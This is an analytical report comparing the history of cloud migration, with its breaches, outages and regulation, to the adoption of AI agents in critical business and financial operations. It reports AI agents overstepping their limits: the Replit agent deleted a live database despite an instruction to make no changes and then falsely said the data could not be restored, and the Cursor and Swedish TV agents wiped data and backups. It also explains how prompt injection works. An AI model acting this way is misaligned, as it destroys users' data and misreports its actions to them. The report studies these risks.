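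The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, fined Capital One for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved significant operations to the public cloud, and for being slow to correct the problem (OCC, 2020). It did not fine Amazon, in line with the shared responsibility model.

Capital One argued that the flaw was "not specific to the cloud" and that running on the cloud had helped the bank find and fix it quickly. The bank had an obvious interest in saying so, but its first point is correct, since a misconfigured firewall can also expose a firm's own servers. The cloud did make it easier for one person to find the same kind of mistake at many firms, because they all used the same provider. Capital One continued its migration and finished it the following year.

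Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data in the cloud, had a similar problem in 2024. Criminals logged in to customers' accounts with passwords that malware had stolen from other computers, in some cases years earlier. The accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* names Ticketmaster and Santander among the organisations affected. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials and found no break-in at Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek.

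Under the shared responsibility model, the Snowflake customers whose data was stolen were at fault. But Snowflake had made multi-factor authentication optional, and after the thefts it said it was working on a plan to require it. When up to 165 customers can make the same mistake, the provider's default setting is part of the cause. Later customers are safer because Snowflake now makes that decision for them.

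### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

In 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to China read email that Microsoft hosted for the US government. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the breach. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most detailed public account of a cloud provider's security failure.

When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key, and the mail system checks the signature. The group had obtained one of these keys and could sign its own passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but did not. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Together, these flaws let the group open almost any mailbox on the service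 worldwide. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and the victims included the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China.

No customer could have prevented this with better settings, but the State Department detected it with an alert it had written itself. The alert relied on a log of who opened which mailbox. Microsoft included that log only in a more expensive licence, so a customer on a cheaper plan would not have had it. The panel recommended that cloud providers supply such logs at no extra charge. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

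In early 2023, Google staff left a field blank in an internal tool while setting up part of a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that manages more than A$135 billion. The system filled in a one-year term by default and deleted the private cloud when the term ended in May 2024. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system sends warnings only when a customer asks for a deletion, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024).

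UniSuper had paid for copies in two locations to protect against this kind of loss, but the deletion removed both, according to its joint statement with Google (UniSuper, 2024). Copies in two cities protect against a fire or a power cut, but not against an instruction that applies to both. According to the joint statement, the fund recovered using backups held with another provider, though Google later said that backups in its own storage also survived. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) concluded that the fund would have lost everything on Google Cloud without the outside backups, which looks too strong given Google's later account. Google also says that it deleted only one private cloud, although many reports said it had deleted UniSuper's whole account.

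UniSuper needed up to 14 days to restore all its systems. An independent audit blamed the cloud provider, and the fund responded with tighter rules for managing its suppliers (UniSuper, 2025).

Google described the deletion as a one-off, and the exact fault probably was. But a provider can also cut off a customer by blocking its account. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that on 20 May 2026 Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications, and took Railway offline.

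The Amazon outage came from software that Amazon had built to prevent outages. DynamoDB, one of Amazon's database services, relies on address records that other computers use to find it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program writes lists of current addresses, and three copies of a second program put those lists into use. Each copy checks at the start that its list is newer than the one in use. On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy was running very slowly, and another put a newer list into use and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, then replaced the newer list with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old list, and with it every address for the service in northern Virginia, so other computers could not find the database even though it was still there.

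The software couldn't repair the damage, so engineers repaired it by hand in under three hours. The outage lasted another eleven and a half hours because other systems depended on the database. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost track of them and was overwhelmed when it tried to catch up. Amazon had no procedure for that situation. Servers already running kept working, but for much of the day customers couldn't reliably start new ones. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

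The outage also affected customers who had avoided Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some users of Amazon's data-analysis service couldn't run queries anywhere in the world, because the service checked their identity through Virginia. A firm can choose where its workloads run, but it usually can't see all of its provider's internal dependencies.

### Whether adoption slowed

Amazon's cloud revenue grew 20.2% year over year in the quarter before the outage, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS hails return to accelerated growth with Q3 results*. Amazon (2026) reported that growth rose to 24% in the quarter of the outage and to 39.3% a year later, when annualized revenue was $184 billion. Its rivals also grew quickly after their own failures. In the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's Azure grew by 40% and Google Cloud by 34%, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth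 accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*.

Snowflake is the only one of the companies whose growth fell. Its product revenue grew 30% in the financial year to January 2025, down from 38% the year before. But growth had already fallen from 70% to 38% the previous year, so the thefts probably explain little of the decline.

Revenue is a weak test, though, because demand for AI pushed it up and lock-in keeps unhappy customers from leaving. New customers are a better test because they aren't locked in.

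Eurostat's figures show no sign that new customers held back. Cloud adoption among EU firms grew at almost exactly the same rate from 2023 to 2025 as in the years before, although that period includes the aftermath of the Microsoft intrusion and both 2024 events. If these events had cut growth by a third, adoption in 2025 would have been about 2.5 points lower, which the survey would probably have detected. A cut of a tenth would have lowered it by less than a point, too little to detect. So we can rule out a large effect on first adoption but not a small one.

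The events could also have made firms more reluctant to move their most important systems, though one case counts against this. On 20 October 2025, the day of the Amazon outage, NAB (2025), one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it had added Google Cloud to the services it already used from Microsoft and Amazon. Google had deleted the systems of a large Australian pension fund 17 months earlier. Almost 90% of the bank's applications were already in the cloud. Using three providers may be a response to outages, though the bank gave other reasons too. The Amazon outage set off a debate among engineers about backup arrangements and leaving the public cloud (InfoQ, 2025). Firms seem to have responded mostly with backup arrangements.

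### Prompt injection

Companies that use AI have the cloud's security problems and at least one new problem, prompt injection. In most software, programmers can keep commands separate from data, so a payroll program won't raise an employee's salary because the employee's address contains the words "double my pay". A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or an invoice, and the model follows them.

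The damage depends on what the system can do. If an insurer's assistant only summarises letters, an instruction planted in a letter can produce a misleading summary. If the assistant can also approve payments and search customer records, the same instruction could cost money or expose data.

No developer has found a complete fix. Suppliers train models to ignore such instructions and filter out suspicious text, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. Limiting what the agent can do gives stronger protection. For example, the insurer could stop an agent that reads outside documents from sending data out of the company, or have a clerk approve each payment.

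Prompt injection fits awkwardly into the shared responsibility model. The supplier controls how well the AI model resists attacks, and the customer controls what the agent can reach. But an insurer's claims agent has to read documents from strangers, so the insurer can set every permission sensibly and still be open to attack. Capital One, by contrast, could have closed its gap by correcting a setting.

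### What has gone wrong so far

The largest known theft of company data through an AI product relied on stolen access keys rather than prompt injection. Businesses put Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, on their websites and connected it to their Salesforce accounts to record sales leads. In August 2025, thieves stole the keys that Drift used for these connections and copied data from customers' Salesforce accounts over about ten days. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected, and these included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

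The Drift theft was a familiar supplier security failure and did not involve Drift's language model. It reached four times as many organisations as the Snowflake thefts because a single company held access credentials for all of them. It also involved more parties than the shared responsibility model allows for. Salesforce's platform was not at fault, and its customers had made no obvious mistake in their settings, but they had chosen to give Drift access. Cloudflare told its clients that it was responsible for the tools it chose. Each AI tool that a firm connects to its records adds another company from which credentials can be stolen.

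Other incidents involved no theft. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

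In April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus model in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the database of a start-up called PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) gives a fuller account, though on a community blog. The agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the live database and its backups.

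In a similar accident at a Swedish television production in 2026, an AI agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted a finished season of *The Challenge* weeks before its release, and a backup also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The production lost hundreds of days of work and postponed the premiere, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*.

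Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has a reason to look hard for such cases. The count can't be converted to a rate, since nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble. The true number of cases is probably far higher than 188, because a large company that lost data this way would have good reason to keep quiet unless its customers noticed.

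As with cloud, the Replit and Drift incidents have not visibly slowed first adoption of AI, which kept rising in the US Census Bureau's survey over the following year.

### Is this customer misconfiguration again?

Security companies often tell clients that with AI, as with the cloud, customers will cause most of the trouble through careless settings. This is largely true of the start-up, PocketOS, and the television production. PocketOS left a powerful key where the agent could find it, and the key also gave access to the backups. The television production gave an agent access to the only good copy of its work. A firm that kept its backups out of the agent's reach, as UniSuper kept some of its own with another provider, would have had a short disruption and then restored its data.

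The claim fits Replit and Drift less well. Replit supplied both the agent and the database, and it had not yet separated test data from live data, so its customer had no such setting to get wrong. Replit improved the default afterwards, as Snowflake did. The Drift thefts began with a failure in a supplier's own security. Four cases are too few to estimate a percentage, but they don't support blaming customers for most AI incidents.

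Agents also make bad security settings more dangerous. A forgotten key in a company's code may do no harm for years, because a thief has to find it first and employees who come across it know not to use it. At PocketOS, the agent found the key during ordinary work and used it within the same task. Firms that have tolerated poorly managed permissions for a decade may discover the problems all at once when they introduce agents. This is another reason to expect agents to spread more slowly than assistants.

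A correctly configured system can also take a harmful action. Suppose a retailer lets an agent grant refunds of up to £200. The agent misreads the returns policy and grants 5,000 refunds of £100 that it should have refused, which costs the retailer £500,000. Nobody broke in, the supplier's service ran normally, and the retailer had set the permissions as it intended. The fault was in neither the platform, which the shared responsibility model assigns to the supplier, nor the settings, which it assigns to the customer.

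Defenders of the model can reply that a customer who gives an agent too many permissions has misconfigured it. This is a good answer for PocketOS, because an agent doing routine programming work doesn't need to be able to delete backups. But the retailer's refund agent has to be able to grant refunds to be useful. The retailer could set a lower limit, but the agent could still make wrong decisions within that limit.

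### Who pays when an agent does harm

Contracts mostly leave such losses with the customer. Suppliers of cloud and AI services usually cap their liability at about a year's fees, exclude lost profits, and warn that a model's output may be wrong. If the retailer pays £60,000 a year for its agent, it could recover at most £60,000 of its £500,000 loss, and only if it could show that the supplier had broken the contract. Cloud customers have had similar terms for years. After an outage, they typically get credit against their next bill, not compensation for lost sales.

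Few cases have reached the courts, and the early ones concern the firm that uses the AI, not the company that supplies it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to argue with, since the passenger had dealt only with Air Canada. A California law in force since January 2026 similarly stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to those who develop, modify or use AI, but doesn't specify how they should divide the damages.

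In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data, but companies can't use it to recover business losses. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The retailer would therefore still have to rely on its contract.

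Bank supervisors already hold banks responsible for the risks of the services they buy, as the Capital One fine illustrates. A bank whose AI agent makes wrong payments should expect its supervisor to ask what tests it ran before letting the agent make payments, much as the OCC asked how Capital One had assessed the risks before moving to the cloud.

Insurance covers some losses from breaches and outages. Capital One's policy covered a hacker's theft, but cyber policies generally cover break-ins and system failures, so they may not cover refunds that an AI agent was authorised to issue but issued wrongly. Some general liability policies have also become narrower. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Some insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI errors, including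 through the Lloyd's market in London since 2025, but they have little claims data for pricing these new policies.

The retailer can buy such cover, lower the agent's refund limit or have a clerk approve every refund. The last two need no insurer and are easy to set up, so most firms will probably start there. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises companies to limit agents' autonomy and plan for recovery. If the agent can refund only £20 without approval, the retailer's loss on those 5,000 refunds falls from £500,000 to at most £100,000. Surveys would still count the retailer as an AI user, but its clerks would be doing much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

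## How long critical operations took to move

A bank whose payment system fails on payday may leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent. Firms usually moved critical operations like this to the cloud last, so the time they took to move them is the closest precedent for adopting AI agents in core systems.

### What regulators call critical

Financial regulators define a critical operation by what would happen if it failed. The most exact wording is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets technology rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms (text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*). Under DORA, a function is "critical or important" if disrupting it would materially impair the firm's finances or the soundness or continuity of its services, or if stopping it or doing it badly would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or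 with financial law. Checking payments for money laundering therefore counts, although customers never see it.

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, leaves more to judgement. Under its principles, whether an operation is critical depends on the bank and its role in the financial system. Currency settlement may be critical at a bank that settles trades for others but not at a small savings bank. British regulators use the term "important business services" and require each firm to set the maximum length of disruption it could tolerate for each one. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within those limits.

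Two banks can therefore run identical software while only one classifies it as critical, so surveys of critical use are less precise than surveys of adoption.

### Email first, ledgers last

Most cloud migrations began with email and public websites, went on to newly written applications and finished with core records, such as a bank's ledger. If an email move goes wrong, the firm can usually return to its old server. An error in a ledger can spread to the dozens of other programs connected to it before anyone notices.

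Eurostat's figures show the same order across the EU. In 2025, 45% of firms bought cloud email and 16% bought cloud software for core business records (ERP). If cloud ERP spreads at the pace of cloud in general, it will reach 45% roughly ten years after email did. Among firms that have an ERP system, 30% to 39% rent it as a cloud service, and counting only these firms cuts the lag to two to four years. But firms with ERP systems are larger than average and probably more likely to use cloud email, so that estimate is too low. Case histories give a better idea of where the lag falls between two and ten years.

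### Netflix and Capital One

In August 2008 a corrupted database stopped Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days, and the company decided to leave its own data centres for Amazon's cloud. Netflix says it had moved most of its systems, including everything its customers used directly, before 2015. It then worked on billing and on customer and employee data, and in early January 2016 it shut the last part of the data centre behind its streaming service. The migration took almost seven and a half years.

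Netflix moved streaming, the core of its business, to the cloud before it moved billing. A film that fails to play spoils one evening and may work on the next attempt, but a billing error puts wrong charges on customers' cards and can take months to correct. How hard a system's mistakes are to undo may be a better guide to when it moves than how much revenue depends on it.

Netflix rebuilt nearly all its systems for the cloud because it thought that copying them across unchanged would bring the data centre's problems along. It split one large program into hundreds of small services and replaced its central release schedule with teams that made their own decisions. It had a strong reason to hurry, since viewing grew about a thousandfold in eight years and it could not have installed its own servers fast enough. It also had engineers whom most insurers could not hire. An old company without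 that urgency or those engineers should expect to take longer, unless it rebuilds less.

Capital One's migration took about as long, at six to eight years depending on the starting date. The bank dates its technology overhaul to 2012 and began testing Amazon's cloud around 2014, when it had eight data centres. It aimed to cut these to three by 2018, and it closed the last one in 2020. Capital One was a young bank for its size, independent only since the 1990s, and it employed thousands of software engineers.

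After Capital One closed its own data centres, some of its critical operations still ran outside the cloud, on a supplier's machines. In January 2025 a power failure at that supplier, FIS, which processes transactions for banks, disrupted deposits and payments for Capital One customers over several days.

These two firms finished their migrations, and companies that finish are more likely to publicize it. GEICO completed most of its migration, then began moving many of its workloads back out of the cloud. Based on this small sample, which favors successes, seven years is a fair estimate for a large, capable company that is committed to moving, but a poor one for an average company.

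### Cloud First and Cloud Smart

The US government set itself a much faster pace. The White House announced a policy called Cloud First in December 2010 and developed it into a strategy in February 2011. Each agency had to move three services of its choice to the cloud, one within a year and the other two within eighteen months. According to the strategy, an estimated $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending could go to the cloud.

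The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2014 that seven large agencies were spending 2% of their IT budgets on cloud services, up from 1% two years earlier. The strategy had put the potential share at a quarter across the government. The agencies had not assessed the cloud as an option for about two-thirds of their IT investments. Officials said these were mostly older systems still in service, and that they would consider the cloud when the systems were due for replacement.

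The agencies met the requirement of three services each, but the policy did little to move their most important systems, since an agency can satisfy such a rule with a website and an email contract.

The Trump administration published a successor, Cloud Smart, as a draft in 2018 and in final form in 2019. It told agencies to use the cloud where it suited the job, and focused on security, procurement and staff skills, the areas where agencies had got stuck.

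In 2019 GAO identified the ten critical federal systems most in need of modernisation, which were about 8 to 51 years old. When it checked again in 2025, agencies had finished modernising three. Modernising a system doesn't always mean moving it to the cloud, so the count is evidence about core systems in general. It still suggests that fourteen years of cloud policy had not made old systems easy to replace.

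### The Pentagon's contract

The Defense Department lost nearly four years to contracting before it had moved any system. In September 2017 its leaders ordered faster adoption of the cloud, and officials designed a single-supplier contract for the whole department, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Oracle challenged the choice of a single supplier in court and lost. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and Amazon then sued, arguing that President Trump had interfered with the decision. A judge halted the work in February 2020, and in July 2021 the department cancelled JEDI, saying the contract no longer met its needs.

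The department awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. Getting a department-wide contract had taken more than five years. Individual services bought cloud computing under smaller contracts in the meantime, so the delay applied only to the shared system.

The size of the Pentagon's contract, and the choice of a single winner for the whole department, probably explain more of the delay than the secrecy of its data does. The CIA, whose data was as sensitive as anything the Pentagon held, chose Amazon in 2013 to build a separate cloud for the intelligence agencies at a cost of about $600 million. IBM contested the award, but a court settled the matter within months, and the service opened in 2014.

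### TSB's weekend

The British bank TSB is the best-documented case of a core system replacement going wrong. TSB had once been part of Lloyds and was still renting Lloyds's systems when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. TSB planned to move to a new platform that Sabadell's IT company would run for it in data centres, not in a public cloud.

TSB moved the records of its 5.2 million customers over one weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed under the load. Up to 1.9 million people could not get into their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The failure cost it £330 million that year, and its regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

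The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found that the bank had chosen to move nearly everything at once, that the board had not pressed hard enough on whether the timetable was realistic, and that the supplier had performance-tested only one of the two data centres. A gradual move would have limited the damage, but moving cautiously costs any bank money, and TSB would have had to run two systems side by side and pay Lloyds for longer.

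### What took the time

| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | August 2008 | January 2016 | 7 years 5 months |
| Capital One | 2012–2014 | 2020 | 6–8 years |
| US agencies, ten critical old systems | 2019 | Three finished by 2025 | Over 6 years for most |
| Pentagon, department-wide contract | September 2017 | December 2022 (contract only) | 5 years 3 months |
| TSB, core banking | 2015 | April 2018 (stable in December) | About 3 years |

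TSB was the fastest, and its result does not recommend the speed.

Old code is slow to move mainly because nobody fully knows what it does. The IRS's main system for individual taxpayer records dates from the 1960s, and much of it is in assembly language, which few people now read. The IRS began its current attempt to replace the system in 2009 and still relied on it in 2025. The rules in such a program may not be recorded anywhere else, so engineers have to work them out from the code before rewriting it.

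Critical systems take longer to test because the new version has to give the right answer in rare cases as well as common ones. A bank that wants to compare the old and new systems on a year-end run, for example, has to wait until year-end. The time staff need to learn also limits the pace. Netflix cites the new skills it had to learn, and Brand and colleagues found that firms kept getting better at using the cloud for up to four years.

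Other delays came mainly from security authorisation, procurement and replacement schedules rather than engineering. Since 2011, companies selling cloud services to federal agencies have needed a security authorisation under FedRAMP. GAO reported in 2024 that agencies and providers put the cost of getting one at $300,000 to $3.7 million. That expense is serious for a small software firm, though trivial for Amazon, so it reduced agencies' choice of products. The Pentagon spent years on competition and litigation over cloud contracts. The agencies that GAO audited in 2014 were waiting for existing systems to wear out before moving to the cloud.

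Better tools shorten the engineering much more than the waiting. These histories don't clearly separate the two, but Netflix seems to have spent nearly all of its migration time on engineering, while the Pentagon spent nearly all of its time waiting. Most regulated firms probably fall somewhere in between.

### Supervisors and the few suppliers

Bank supervisors worried that if hundreds of banks ran critical operations on the same few clouds, one failure could hit all of them on the same day. No single bank could deal with that risk. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, has monitored cloud providers since 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight.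 Parliament legislated for that oversight in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025.

The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" only if it believes that a failure in the company's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them. The company usually has three months to argue its case, and the Treasury expects to decide within about three months after that.

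The UK's designations of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, the first four, took effect on 13 July 2026. The companies must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, particularly during major incidents (Financial Conduct Authority, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). Three regulators oversee the companies jointly: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how financial firms treat customers. The law sets no limit on the number of designations (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg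 and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3, which handles payments, runs its service on several clouds at once.

The EU acted sooner. DORA began to apply in January 2025, and that November EU regulators named 19 companies whose services they would supervise directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). DORA also requires financial firms to write an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical function, so an insurer that runs its claims system on Microsoft's cloud has to plan how it would move the system off.

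The British rules came after firms already depended on the cloud providers they cover. By the time of the first designations, the Treasury had found that about two-thirds of British firms relied on the same four providers, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’*. Supervisors' concern evidently didn't stop banks from moving, but it added documents, tests and negotiations to each move of a critical operation. Some banks probably held back core systems until they knew what the rules would be, though nobody has measured how many.

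Specialist AI developers could face the same oversight much earlier in their history than cloud providers did. None of the nine designated companies is mainly a developer of AI models, although Google and Microsoft both sell AI. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee called this year for major AI and cloud providers to be designated before the end of 2026. For cloud, eight years passed between the first monitoring and the first designation, but the law now exists, so the Treasury could designate an AI company about six months after regulators recommended it.

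### AI in British finance

In the American worker survey that Allen cites, 63% of people in the financial sector used generative AI at work in late 2025, the highest share of the five industries compared. The best evidence on AI use in critical operations is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

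Firms in the survey rate the "materiality" of each AI system, meaning its impact. High materiality is the closest available measure of whether a system supports a critical operation, though the two are not quite the same.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems rated high in materiality | 16% | 7% |
| All AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
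| High-materiality systems that come from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

Firms had more high-materiality AI systems than in 2024 even though the share of systems rated that way fell from 16% to 7%, according to Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The fall therefore wasn't a retreat from important uses. The total number of AI systems must have grown to more than 2.3 times its earlier level. Much of the growth came in operations and IT, which went from about 22% of systems to 31%. Low materiality ratings were most common in that area in the 2024 survey, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. Part of the growth may also reflect a different set of firms answering, and the regulators caution against direct comparison.

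Firms' use of outside suppliers has grown fastest for their highest-stakes systems. In 2024, 16% of bought systems had a high rating, the same share as for other systems. The 2026 figures imply that about 10% of bought systems and 5% of those built in-house have one. Yet only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, so some may test bought systems less thoroughly than their own.

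The survey also covers how much AI agents can do without a person. Of the firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

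Two per cent of the 105 firms is two firms. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades on its own. Banks have used conventional trading programs for decades, so their reluctance is about AI judgement rather than automation.

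The 2% is not comparable with the 2% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), so the two figures don't show whether autonomy has changed. The 2024 figure is the share of AI uses that made decisions with full autonomy, and it covered every kind of AI, including older models. The later figure is the share of firms with a broadly autonomous agent. A firm with a hundred ordinary systems and one such agent would count fully towards the later figure and hardly at all towards the 2024 figure.

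Firms' controls lag behind their use of AI. Although 94% had company-wide AI policies, only around half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Firms mentioned security and resilience most often as a constraint on suppliers' AI (40%). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) links advances in AI agents to growing cyber and operational risk, and cites recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control. A supervisor who holds that view is unlikely to approve an agent that makes payments without close scrutiny.

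### Hospitals and a nuclear plant

Health care is a partial exception to the pattern of critical operations coming last. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic patient records, according to the federal office for health IT, most often to estimate which inpatients were at risk. These models are used directly in patient care, but they only raise alerts, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do.

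Hospitals sometimes adopted these tools before anyone outside the supplier had tested them properly. Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals already had it when University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own patients in 2021. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

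Careful testing of AI in Swedish breast screening took nearly five years, from the trial's first patient in 2021 to the publication of its results on missed cancers in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored each image for risk, and two radiologists read only those with the highest scores. One read the rest, so a radiologist still looked at every image. Among the first 80,000 women, the number of readings fell by 44%, and the AI-supported group had slightly more cancers detected. The researchers then had to wait for cancers that appeared between screenings, which are the ones screening had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

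Pacific Gas and Electric uses generative AI at Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, to help staff search technical documents. The AI does not run the reactor, so although the plant is a highly critical site, this use is about as consequential as cloud email.

These cases, like the British survey, suggest that AI enters critical operations early as an adviser and late as a decision-maker. The cloud had no real equivalent of the adviser role, because a ledger either runs on Amazon's servers or it doesn't. A forecaster who counts AI "in critical operations" needs to say which role they mean, because the 2026 figures are around 80% of British financial firms for advice on decisions of some kind and about 2% for broad autonomy.

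### The EU's later deadlines

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk. This includes many systems that a supervisor would call critical, such as credit scoring, software that sorts emergency calls, and safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. Suppliers must manage risks, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

Most of these duties were to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

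The delay could speed up adoption or slow it down. A lender can introduce a credit model in early 2027 without meeting the duties, and the Act largely exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A cautious buyer may still wait for the standards, because a system bought now might need expensive changes later. For banks, either effect is probably small, since DORA and their supervisors already require testing and exit plans. An ambulance service choosing software to sort emergency calls has more reason to wait, because the standards will help it decide what to require from the supplier.

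## How AI differs from cloud and what that does to the forecast

Large companies that committed to the cloud took about seven years to move their systems. A forecaster who applies that figure to AI agents has to adjust it for differences between the two technologies. Some should speed up AI adoption and others should slow it, and several matter a great deal for an agent that blocks payments but hardly at all for an assistant that drafts emails.

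### AI arrives on top of the cloud

A company moving to the cloud in 2012 was often signing its first contract for rented computing and training its first staff to secure it, whereas a company adopting AI now usually already has those contracts and staff, as well as digital records.

The best evidence that this helps comes from the 2018 Annual Business Survey, a mandatory survey that the US Census Bureau sent to about 850,000 firms. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) found a hierarchy of adoption. Firms that used an advanced technology, such as robots or machine learning, almost always bought cloud services too, and the vast majority of cloud buyers kept digital records. Most users of machine learning ran several IT functions in the cloud, usually three or more.

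McElheran, Li and colleagues used the same survey in *AI adoption in America*. After controlling for firms' size, age, industry and state, they found that firms that bought cloud services were 5 percentage points more likely to use AI, and firms with digital records were 2 points more likely. These differences are large given that only about 6% of all firms used AI at the time.

This should make AI spread faster than cloud did, but the survey doesn't prove it. Managers who like new technology may buy both, in which case owning one doesn't speed up the other. Firms in finance, insurance and real estate are also an awkward case, because they ranked high for digital records, yet fewer than 6% used AI. Good data and cloud contracts were evidently not enough to get most of them to adopt it.

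More recent figures suggest that firms are starting to use AI much sooner than they started using cloud. Capital One began testing Amazon's cloud about eight years after Amazon started renting out servers. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, 80% of the financial firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, only a year or two after suppliers began selling them widely. Most of those agents only support human decisions, so the firms' use of them is still limited.

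Staff can also start using AI without a project, a budget or permission. Cloud had unofficial users too, so the difference is one of degree. It helps only the adoption of assistants, because an employee can paste a letter into a chatbot but can't connect an agent to the payments system.

### A product that improves while firms adopt it

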